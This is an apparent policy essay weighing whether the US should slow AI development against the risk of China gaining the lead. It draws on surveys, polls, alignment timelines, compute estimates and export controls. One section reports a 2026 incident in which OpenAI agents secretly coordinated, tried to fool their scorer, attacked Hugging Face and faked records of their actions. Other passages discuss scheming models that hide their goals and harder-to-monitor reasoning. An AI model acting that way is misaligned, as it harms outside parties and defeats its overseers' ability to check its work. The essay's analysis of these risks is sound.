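The survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, is still the main source for what AI researchers think. The researchers disagreed widely, which the median and mean answers given earlier don't show. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of the more than 2,700 researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The questions covered both extinction and a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, so the answers are closer to our definition of takeover than a forecast of extinction alone would be. Smith says that later, smaller surveys found similar numbers.

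The same survey asked researchers how worrying authoritarian use of AI was, but didn't ask for its probability. More than half thought that authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This scenario is also much less extreme than a superintelligence that gives the Communist Party lasting power over other countries. Someone could think that very unlikely even if they were certain that a ruler would use AI to police a country.

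The researchers also gave these answers before the events of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the speed-up in AI research that helped to change Amodei's mind. A new survey would probably find different numbers, though it isn't clear how much they would change.

Professional forecasters have sometimes separated takeover from other AI disasters. In 2022 the newsletter Future Matters reported the combined estimates of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. They gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and a 38% chance of an AI existential catastrophe of any kind if people developed AGI by 2070. The two figures have different conditions and deadlines, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. But they also attributed roughly four fifths of their total AI risk to takeover.

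The remaining fifth is about as close as these forecasts come to a probability of authoritarian capture. It could include a permanent dictatorship, but also a war or an engineered pandemic, and the dictatorship needn't be Chinese. At most, it suggests that these forecasters in 2022 thought takeover was much more likely than all other AI routes to an existential catastrophe combined. It leaves out any Chinese-controlled future that is worse than an American one but not an existential catastrophe, and for someone with an L of 0.2, those futures might be most of the danger from China.

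### What the public would give up

Polls of Americans include a direct choice between safety and staying ahead of China, which the expert surveys do not. The results vary a lot depending on the question.

The Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 found the largest majority for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten favored developing AI carefully to manage potential risks, and two in ten favored advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters could choose the careful option without accepting that the United States would fall behind, so the question made caution seem to require fairly little sacrifice.

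*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to the Politico Poll of September 2026 saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. When asked whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind, they were split. Trump's voters were especially likely to put weight on keeping the lead. Many people who believe in the danger are apparently unwilling to give up the lead to reduce it, which is consistent if they have a high L or doubt that slowing would help.

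But voters don't always split when a question mentions that the United States might lose its lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey that also forced voters to choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules despite that risk. "Stricter rules" may sound milder than "slowing down", and the survey came before the summer's incidents and before the argument over a slowdown became national news.

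An older poll by America's New Majority Project measured China's effect on opinion more directly by asking the same question twice. At first, about 19% wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% did, though half still preferred limits on AI development. The 14-point increase is sizable, but smaller than one might expect from the way officials talk about Chinese leadership in AI.

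Polls that don't make people choose between racing and slowing down are easy to misread. The same person could easily believe that U.S. leadership in AI is crucial and that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A supporter of racing could support the first view by quoting RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, which is based on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people. A supporter of slowing down could quote the 64% of Americans who agreed with the second view in polling cited by Roussel and colleagues.

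*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in an autumn 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. The poll asked people to rate several aims separately, so the ratings don't measure how much of one aim they would give up for another.

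Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. Fear of misuse could make someone want to beat China to superintelligence, but it could just as well make them distrust an American government or company that had it.

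None of these questions mentions a superintelligence under the Communist Party's control. One respondent might take "falling behind China" to mean permanent subordination, while another might take it to mean slightly worse software. Pollsters could get much closer to measuring L by asking respondents about the gamble that defines it. They could also ask how much people think a slowdown would reduce the risk of takeover.

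## How much slowing down would lower the risk of misalignment

Slowing down gives people more time to work on alignment, which lowers the risk only if they use the time and the work succeeds. Estimates of how much time alignment needs range from hardly any to several generations of researchers.

### What more time could achieve

One view is that alignment is easy or hard by nature, so extra effort changes little. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) that the alignment problem for roughly human-level AI might be "easy, trivial or nonexistent" or might be "fiendishly hard". He didn't conclude that effort was useless. But someone who is nearly sure that one of these extremes is true should expect little from a slowdown, because labs would solve an easy problem even in a hurry, and more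 time wouldn't help them solve a hard enough one.

President Trump's view that the warnings are exaggerated is close to the easy extreme. MIRI is close to the hard extreme, at least for current methods, which it expects to lead to extinction. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* objected that its argument relies heavily on AI going very quickly from near-human ability to superintelligence. The commenter thought that if researchers had three years to work on near-human systems first, it would be much harder to say whether a takeover was likely.

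Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of misalignment, because today's models give researchers real failures to study. The extra time has to come before models reach what he calls critical levels of capability.

Using extra time to study today's models assumes that the lessons will still apply to much more capable ones. They might not apply to scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while it waits for a chance to act on its own. If every scheming model above some level of ability could hide what it was doing, researchers could study only the schemers they caught, but they would need methods that work on models able to take over. An extra year would help much less if those models were far more capable than the ones researchers could catch.

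Kokotajlo holds a third view, that a few years would not be nearly enough. He told 80,000 Hours that the work would probably take more than a year, and that even a decade might not be enough if only humans did the research. Like MIRI, he doubts that testing would expose a clever system that was hiding its goals. Developers might also have to stop and retrain several times on the way to superintelligence, and safe methods might be slower.

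Kokotajlo is more hopeful about getting help from AI. He thinks that if researchers could build human-level AIs that were really aligned, a billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed might solve the rest in a few years. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, the plan he wrote with five colleagues, would use a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under that plan, but thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. That large reduction would require a treaty and more than a decade of delay, and he and his co-authors give something like the plan only a 5–20% chance of happening.

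The table shows how these views affect a decision to take one extra year. The risks are invented, though the last row roughly follows Kokotajlo. The break-even points assume that the extra year raises the risk of Chinese control by 30 percentage points, as slowing did in the first example.

| Belief about alignment | Takeover risk at full speed | With one extra year | With ten extra years | Break-even point for one extra year |
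|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Nearly impossible with current methods | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| A year or two makes a big difference | 40% | 15% | 10% | 83% |
| Takes many years | 60% | 55% | 15% | 17% |

A single extra year would achieve little if Trump, MIRI or Kokotajlo is right, despite their many other disagreements. It would help most if people like Amodei are right that alignment could go wrong if rushed but can be solved soon.

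Even a small cut in takeover risk can justify slowing down if the delay adds little risk of Chinese control. If an extra year cut takeover risk by 5 points and added only 2 points of risk of Chinese control, the break-even point would be 250%, and almost everyone who shared Kokotajlo's view should favor the extra year. People who think alignment is easy or nearly impossible would still gain nothing from it.

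Most people should be unsure which row is right. Someone who gives a 30% chance to the first row, 30% to the second and 40% to the third has a P(doom) of about 45% at full speed. The extra year removes 25 points in the 40% of cases where it helps, so it lowers P(doom) by 10 points overall. The break-even point is then 33%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of misalignment so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let three outside researchers work in its offices for six days to find out what its agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyzes more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their private reasoning.

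OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and set up a message board. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they began looking for a way to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They didn't use this method because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI apparently had no such check, so the cheat would have worked.

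The agents instead spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. One of them became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. When agents had little time left, recruiters persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but help the others. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, although news reports usually say that they wanted to steal the answers. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% quickly took part. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers.

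At least 96 of the transcripts also contained faked records of the agents' actions. The tests were small, and whenever a transcript included a reason for an agent's interest in tampering, it was to deceive the scoring program, not people.

This is strong evidence of a problem, since nobody had told the agents to attack another company and they cooperated on a scale that their developer hadn't planned for. It is much weaker evidence that more time would solve it, because the investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behavior or how OpenAI could correct it.

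It does give some hints. More careful testing would have removed many of the impossible tasks, and such testing is easy to skip in a hurry. But the agents would still have been willing to break rules they understood, and another frustrating task might have led them to do so. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a warning from researchers that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

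OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators, then invited them back twice and gave them more data, and they say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. They also used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI read the transcripts, and warn that these AI readers were often unreliable. If explaining one week of misbehavior takes this much work, a lab releasing new models every few months may struggle to explain one model's failures before it has trained the next.

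METR, where two of the investigators work, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log these incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. If later agents are better at hiding, that is a reason to slow down soon, while researchers can still catch them.

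### Progress on seeing inside models

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents wrote down their reasoning without trying to disguise it. Future agents may not do this. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

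Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could replace some of what developers lose. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus mainly on fully understanding a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. It now prioritizes work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Turning a model's internal activity into readable text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

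This is better evidence that time would help than the attack is. Researchers have tools that partly work and a plan to improve them in about the time a short slowdown would provide. If models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, slowing capability could let the tools catch up. But the same announcement is bad news for anyone who wants to be certain that a superintelligence is safe before switching it on. A tool that catches most of today's misbehavior falls far short of fully explaining what a model is doing, and two leading teams have set aside the goal of a full explanation for now.

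Anthropic has also met at least one safety deadline early. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system for finding ways past its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such flaws combined. Anthropic finished on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This shows that concentrated work can produce results within months, but it concerns people misusing AI. Anthropic could measure its success by comparing what the system and the outsiders had found, whereas nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether a very capable model is hiding its goals.

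Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that closing the loopholes models exploit in training and grading their work better should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AIs will find the solution themselves while AI research speeds up.

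Several weak approaches to alignment might add up to a strong one. If researchers had three approaches, each with a 40% chance of working, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. In practice, the same problem could make all three fail. A model good enough at deception might fool both the people grading its work and the tools for reading its thoughts. More time helps most if researchers spend it on approaches that would fail for different reasons.

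### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that spending 5% more than commercial interest justifies would leave perhaps a 50% risk of AI takeover. People have cited him as thinking that the extra 5% would be enough to avoid a takeover, but he has corrected them, saying he claims only a reasonable chance of avoiding one.

If spending 5% on safety were enough, the United States could race almost safely and would have little reason to slow down. If a 50% risk remained after that spending, there may be a lot of risk left for a slowdown to remove. Even someone committed to racing should want to spend the 5%, which would delay development by about 18 days a year if it slowed work by the same proportion.

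*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a wider range of estimates. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7%. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75%.

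The 68-point gap between Plan A and Plan E is one of the largest published estimates of how much human choices could change the risk. Plan A also has far more money, political support and cooperation than Plan E, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of time alone. Greenblatt advised people to focus mainly on Plans C and D, where success depends heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

He has since worked with Thomas Larsen on a more detailed plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. Even if the company followed the plan, misaligned takeover would arguably still be the most likely outcome, according to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. A short lead might still lower the risk by a useful amount, but the risk would remain far from small.

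### When to use the time

How much a pause of a given length reduces the risk could depend on when a company takes it. Greenblatt and Larsen would normally have the company pause once its AIs can automate both AI research and safety work. By then the AIs could do much of the safety work, and researchers could test their methods on more powerful systems. If AI tripled the speed of safety research, a four-month pause then would achieve as much as a year-long pause now. The company would also need to keep some of its lead, because the AIs that took over the research would need time to proceed carefully too.

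Waiting risks losing control of those AIs before the pause begins. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of that risk in exchange for more time at the end, but would stop earlier if the methods for controlling the AIs were likely to fail before then.

Christiano wants labs to pause progress on algorithms now. He thinks they can't yet protect their models and research secrets, so China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving. American labs would then have to keep going even if they saw their own models going wrong. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's estimate of the chance of disaster at full speed as 50%. If the chance of superintelligence within a year is anywhere near one in three, a plan to pause later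 has very little room for delay.

### How a slowdown could fail to help

A lab that slows down could waste the extra time. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, two months before the attack, so the company either hadn't noticed the behavior or hadn't stopped it. Another two months would have helped only if someone had been looking for the behavior. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect companies to do something much less reasonable than their plan, and to increase their models' abilities too quickly.

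A pause could also make the period after it more dangerous. Kokotajlo points out that the world keeps building computing power while a deal holds. If the deal collapsed after some years, labs might resume with 10 or even 100 times as much as before, and AI would then improve faster than if nobody had paused. Under his plan, countries would destroy the data centers they had built since the deal began. A slowdown of a few months would allow much less of this buildup, but labs could still use the time to stockpile chips and ideas.

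Competition could cancel the benefit of slowing down, even if the slower lab did excellent work. Suppose a careful company cuts the risk from its own system from 20% to 10% by slowing down. If there is a 50% chance that a less careful company overtakes it, and that company's system carries a 30% risk, the average risk is still 20%. If the rival's risk were higher than 30%, the slowdown would have raised the average risk. This is the main reason for applying the same rules to every American lab.

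The careful company could try to prevent this by giving its safety methods away. Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors to use methods that add little time or expense, but a company that is racing hard will probably refuse any that make a model much slower or more expensive to build. Greenblatt and Larsen even consider having the leader stop improving its models, let rivals overtake it and put everything into safety research that the rivals could use. They think governments would believe the company's concern because it had given up its lead, but that chief executives are very unlikely to agree to this.

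How much slowing down reduces takeover risk depends on which lab is second as well as on what the leader does with the extra time. If the second lab is American, a law could slow it down too. American law can't slow a Chinese lab, and whether one would catch up depends on how far behind it is and how much of its progress comes from American work.

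## Whether slowing down would give China the lead

The first example assumed that slowing down would add 30 percentage points to the risk of Chinese control. That number combines several guesses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the slowdown lasts long enough for China to get ahead at its present pace, an 80% chance that China keeps up that pace, and a 75% chance that reaching superintelligence first gives the Party lasting control. Multiplying these gives 30%. Someone who puts the first chance at 10% and accepts the other two gets only 6%. If slowing still cuts takeover risk by 5 points, the break-even point rises from 17% to 83%.

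The last guess is the hardest to check. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* casts doubt on it, arguing that rivals can copy a new technology, as the Soviet Union did when it ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. There is much more evidence about the other two.

### How far ahead the United States is

Recent estimates of the American lead run from about two months to a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale of ability, and every model at the frontier of that scale since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months. Asia Society puts it at two or three months.

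Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's seven-week-old Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared K3 with the best American models on two broader scales. K3 was about six weeks behind on an index that gives most of its weight to short programming jobs and agent tasks, and four to five months behind on Epoch's scale, by a preliminary estimate. It also trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

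All of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3 was in July. Anyone planning a slowdown needs the forward gap, which is how long China would take to match today's best American model, and therefore how long the United States could stand still before China caught up. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Zhipu would each match Claude Mythos Preview at the end of December, almost nine months after Anthropic launched it in April. The forward gap was longer than the backward one because Mythos was a big jump and because both Chinese companies were improving more slowly than Anthropic on Epoch's scale.

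The gap in test scores between American and Chinese models has narrowed sharply. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3% by October. A month later, Wang still called the American lead undisputed. The scores and Wang's claim can both be right, because the difference in scores is a poor measure of how long China would take to catch up.

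### Why chips and months point different ways

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers from the number and size of its cooling units in satellite images, which show roughly how much power the chips inside can use. The site, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

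Comparing the biggest sites exaggerates the national gap somewhat. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's computing power, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much as China.

A country with a seventh of the computing power can still be only months behind, partly because no American company has all of America's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10%, DeepSeek's at barely 1% and China's total at 15%. If China put two thirds of its share into one national project, that project would have at least as much computing power as OpenAI.

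Chinese companies also need less computing power to repeat a result than American ones needed to get it first, because they know it is possible and can train on the outputs of American models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted this way. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of this extraction, but that analysts also credit the companies' own efficiency.

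Copying can bring a company close to the leader but does little to help it overtake. A Chinese lab that caught up with a paused American one would have to make the next advance itself, with fewer chips for experiments and fewer copies of AI systems doing research. The gap in computing power therefore better predicts whether China could overtake than whether it could catch up. So a slowdown that lasts slightly longer than the American lead is less dangerous than it looks, unless China has pooled its chips by then.

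### Whether the gap is closing

Asia Society says the American lead fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its export controls. The trend also depends on the test. If the trend lines scaling01 fitted to past results continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones late in 2027 on the index of everyday tasks, but never on Epoch's scale.

The trend may have changed in November, when Washington and the American labs moved to block three things Chinese companies had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented just outside China and the outputs of American models. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes these moves and shows the American lead growing to nine months, from a range of three to six. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. It is too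 early to see the effect in finished models, and Chinese companies got around earlier restrictions.

*America First* speculated that an American slowdown might also slow China. It suggests measuring what share of each new foreign model's abilities comes from the public abilities of American models. This would be one of the most useful numbers in the debate, because if the share were large, the United States could slow down for longer without a treaty.

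### What a long lead and a short lead allow

*Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China three to twelve months behind the United States, according to the translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The table uses both ends of that range and treats the lead as the time China would need, at its present pace, to match today's best American system. It also assumes that the United States keeps two months in reserve in case its estimate of the lead is wrong.

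| | 12-month lead | 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead available to spend | 10 months | 1 month |
| Longest complete stop | 10 months | 1 month |
| Longest period at half speed | 20 months | 2 months |
| Longest complete stop if it also slows China by a quarter | 13 months | Nearly 6 weeks |
| Longest complete stop after waiting a year in which China gains 2 months | 8 months | None |

Stopping for ten months and working at half speed for twenty both delay superintelligence by ten months. The 12-month lead is four times as long as the 3-month lead but allows ten times the delay, because the reserve takes up most of the shorter one.

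Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would use up about two to five months of the lead. That is well within the longer lead but exceeds the shorter one. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes to spend on alignment would exceed both, unless China slows down as well.

### What ordinary safety rules would cost

Few of the safety rules that American legislators were debating in 2025 would have noticeably reduced America's lead over China. The writer Scott Alexander estimated their cost that November in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The main bills required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits that do similar testing, METR and Apollo Research, had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander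 assumed that a large company might have to pay $25 million, a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run.

People at the labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the true cost nearer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for later demands such as outside audits. If the United States could train a model ten times as big as China's best without these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as big with them.

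Alexander also equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 2% loss would set the United States back three to six days. Even if his estimate were several times too low, the delay would still be short. But if the rules doubled the cost of training, the United States would lose about four to seven months, which is most of the lead Wang describes.

The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that the rules cost companies money rather than delay them, since spending more can't shorten a compulsory 60-day wait. The second is that America's advantage in chips carries over to its models. It seems to do so less than Alexander thought. By his conversion, seven times the computing power should give a lead of 10 to 20 months, but Wang estimates the lead at six to nine months. The third is that China stays short of chips, which Alexander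 expected to continue into the 2030s.

He accepts that fear of China would be a relevant objection to rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially. His figures are a good answer to people who oppose even modest rules because of China, but they don't show that a slowdown on Amodei's scale would have little effect on America's lead.

Some rules might even lengthen the US lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased models, and the security that keeps an AI from escaping also helps keep out Chinese spies.

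### Whether China would slow down too

China's leaders don't seem to have planned around superintelligence. Alexander describes a strategy that observers call "fast follow", in which China accepts being a year or two behind on models while it spends about a decade catching up on chips, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A government that expected AI to improve itself rapidly would be unlikely to accept being that far behind on models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also finds Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress, both because resources are short and because of Beijing's priorities. Wang adds that some Chinese researchers expect to reach general intelligence by combining models with robots.

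There are exceptions among the companies. Alexander calls Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, a notable one, and Zhipu wants its next model to train itself. Chinese officials have become much more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI, as in Xi's speech in July and the warning in *Qiushi* in November. The officials' concern is compatible with the companies' ambitions. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) found that in September both the United States and China were expressing concern about AI while racing to build more powerful models.

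A government that doubts superintelligence is possible has little reason to sprint for it when a rival slows down, or to slow down itself. So if the United States slowed down over the next year, I think China would most likely carry on much as before, as fast as its chips allow. That would disappoint anyone hoping for quick Chinese restraint, but it would also fall short of the crash program that advocates of racing fear.

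The talks this autumn have done little to change this. Before the September meeting on AI, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, warned that key groups might not take up the idea of pacing unless one of the two governments made it a priority, and neither did. The dialogue Bessent described in November doesn't commit either country to slowing down. Its channel for reporting incidents could still help if a model escaped, and officials who use it may come to trust each other more.

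The foreign policy scholar Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that if the United States is considering a pause, it has to get serious about securing Chinese restraint in return. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a modest form of this. Whenever a new model crossed an agreed threshold above the state of the art, a waiting period would give defenses time to catch up. The United States would go first, because it is ahead, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models took the lead. China might well agree, because it would give up nothing for now, but for the same reason its agreement would be little evidence that it would keep the promise.

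### How carefully Chinese companies work

If China carried on alone, the danger would depend partly on how its companies test their models. scaling01 points out that the 35 tests Moonshot published for Kimi K3 include none on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or anything else relevant to safety. Moonshot may have run such tests privately, but it can't recall an open-weight model if those tests missed a danger.

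Outside tests suggest that Chinese models have dangerous abilities. *Red Lines* reports that DeepSeek's R1, now an old model, scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6%. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, though its report is about American dependence on those models, which the committee has a clear interest in discouraging.

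scaling01 thinks American labs test much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the real lead, because an American model has been finished for longer by the time it comes out. If so, some of the apparent Chinese catch-up comes from skipping work that a slowdown is supposed to make room for.

This evidence is mostly about misuse by people. It doesn't show whether Moonshot or DeepSeek would notice a model hiding its goals, or would stop if they did. Even OpenAI, with far more money, took two months to stop its agents' message boards. Still, the Chinese labs' lighter testing is a reason to think that one of them would be somewhat more likely to lose control if it led, and so to count a little of the risk of Chinese control as risk of misaligned takeover instead.

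### What export controls buy

Both racers and people who would slow down only as far as the lead allows have reason to support export controls. Anthropic argued in its May paper that democracies mainly have to avoid squandering their advantage or helping the Party catch up. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the lead to gain time for managing risks and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. People who want a worldwide halt can also support part of this, because chips that report their location would make smuggling harder now and could help inspectors check a treaty later.

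Chip export controls affect the lead far more than ordinary safety rules do. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to 10 times, and allowing sales of advanced chips would cut it to about twice. Alexander estimates that the drop from 10 times to twice would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

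Alexander complains that some people who oppose safety rules for fear of China, David Sacks in particular, also want to sell it chips. He has a point, since on these figures the chip sales would shorten the US lead by months, while the safety rules would shorten it by only days.

Critics doubt that the controls work. The historian Sebastian Mallaby, whose argument Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026) summarizes, thinks Chinese companies have got around them by renting foreign data centers, combining older chips and copying American advances. He would rather the United States worked with Beijing on safety. The shrinking gap that Asia Society describes partly supports him. But Chinese labs were still training largely on chips they had stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in afterward, so the controls may not have had their full effect yet. Chinese-made chips will not make up the shortfall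 soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

The controls may also make a joint pause less likely. China Books Review concludes from the Soviet precedent that credible talks on controlling AI won't be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. If so, easing the controls might bring serious talks sooner, as Goldstein and Salib's footrace also suggests.

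Easing the controls would give up the delay that the lead makes possible. In the table, a 12-month lead allows a ten-month delay without anyone's agreement. If a joint pause would last five years, giving up that lead increases the expected delay only if it makes the pause at least 17 percentage points more likely. For a 3-month lead, which allows a one-month delay, less than 2 points would be enough. This comparison makes easing the controls look better than it is, because it ignores the added risk of Chinese control if the talks fail after China has caught up.

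The United States could instead keep the controls and offer to relax them as part of a deal, giving up its lead only after China had agreed to terms that the United States could verify. The offer will lose value as China learns to make its own chips, and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have every incentive to become self-reliant. But Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones, so China should still be willing to bargain for American chips well after most people in this debate expect superintelligence.

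## How bad a Chinese-controlled superintelligence would be

People who agree on every probability in this debate can still disagree about racing if they assign different values to L, the relative loss. Much of that difference comes from how long they think the Party's rule would last and how well they think Americans would use the same power.

### The alternative is American control

It is tempting to judge Chinese control against the future one hopes for, but the United States might not deliver that future either. Suppose 0 is a takeover that kills everyone and 1 is an excellent future, better than either government would probably manage. If American control is worth A on this scale and Chinese control is worth C, then

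L = (A − C) / A

Someone who values American control at 0.9 and Chinese control at 0.3 has an L of about 67%, while someone who values them at 0.5 and 0.3 has an L of 40%. Both think Chinese control would lose 0.7 of the value of an excellent future, and they disagree only about American control. The break-even L was 50% when slowing cut takeover risk by 15 points and raised the risk of Chinese control by 30 points. With those risks, the first person should race and the second should slow down.

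In the LessWrong comments on Tom Davidson's essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader noticed a similar mistake among people who worry about AI. They tend to ask what it would take for the future to go really well, which probably involves humans controlling AI. But to decide what to work on, they need to compare the average future under human control with the average future under AI control. The reader wasn't confident that even US government control would be good.

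### Why this dictatorship might last

Past totalitarian regimes didn't last long. Hitler's lost a war within thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China both became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck. He thought such a regime survives only if each new generation of leaders still believes in it. As long as freer countries exist, the regime must either let its future leaders learn from those countries, which demoralizes them, or fall dangerously behind. Caplan concluded that the great dangers were any technology that solved the problem of succession and any movement toward world government.

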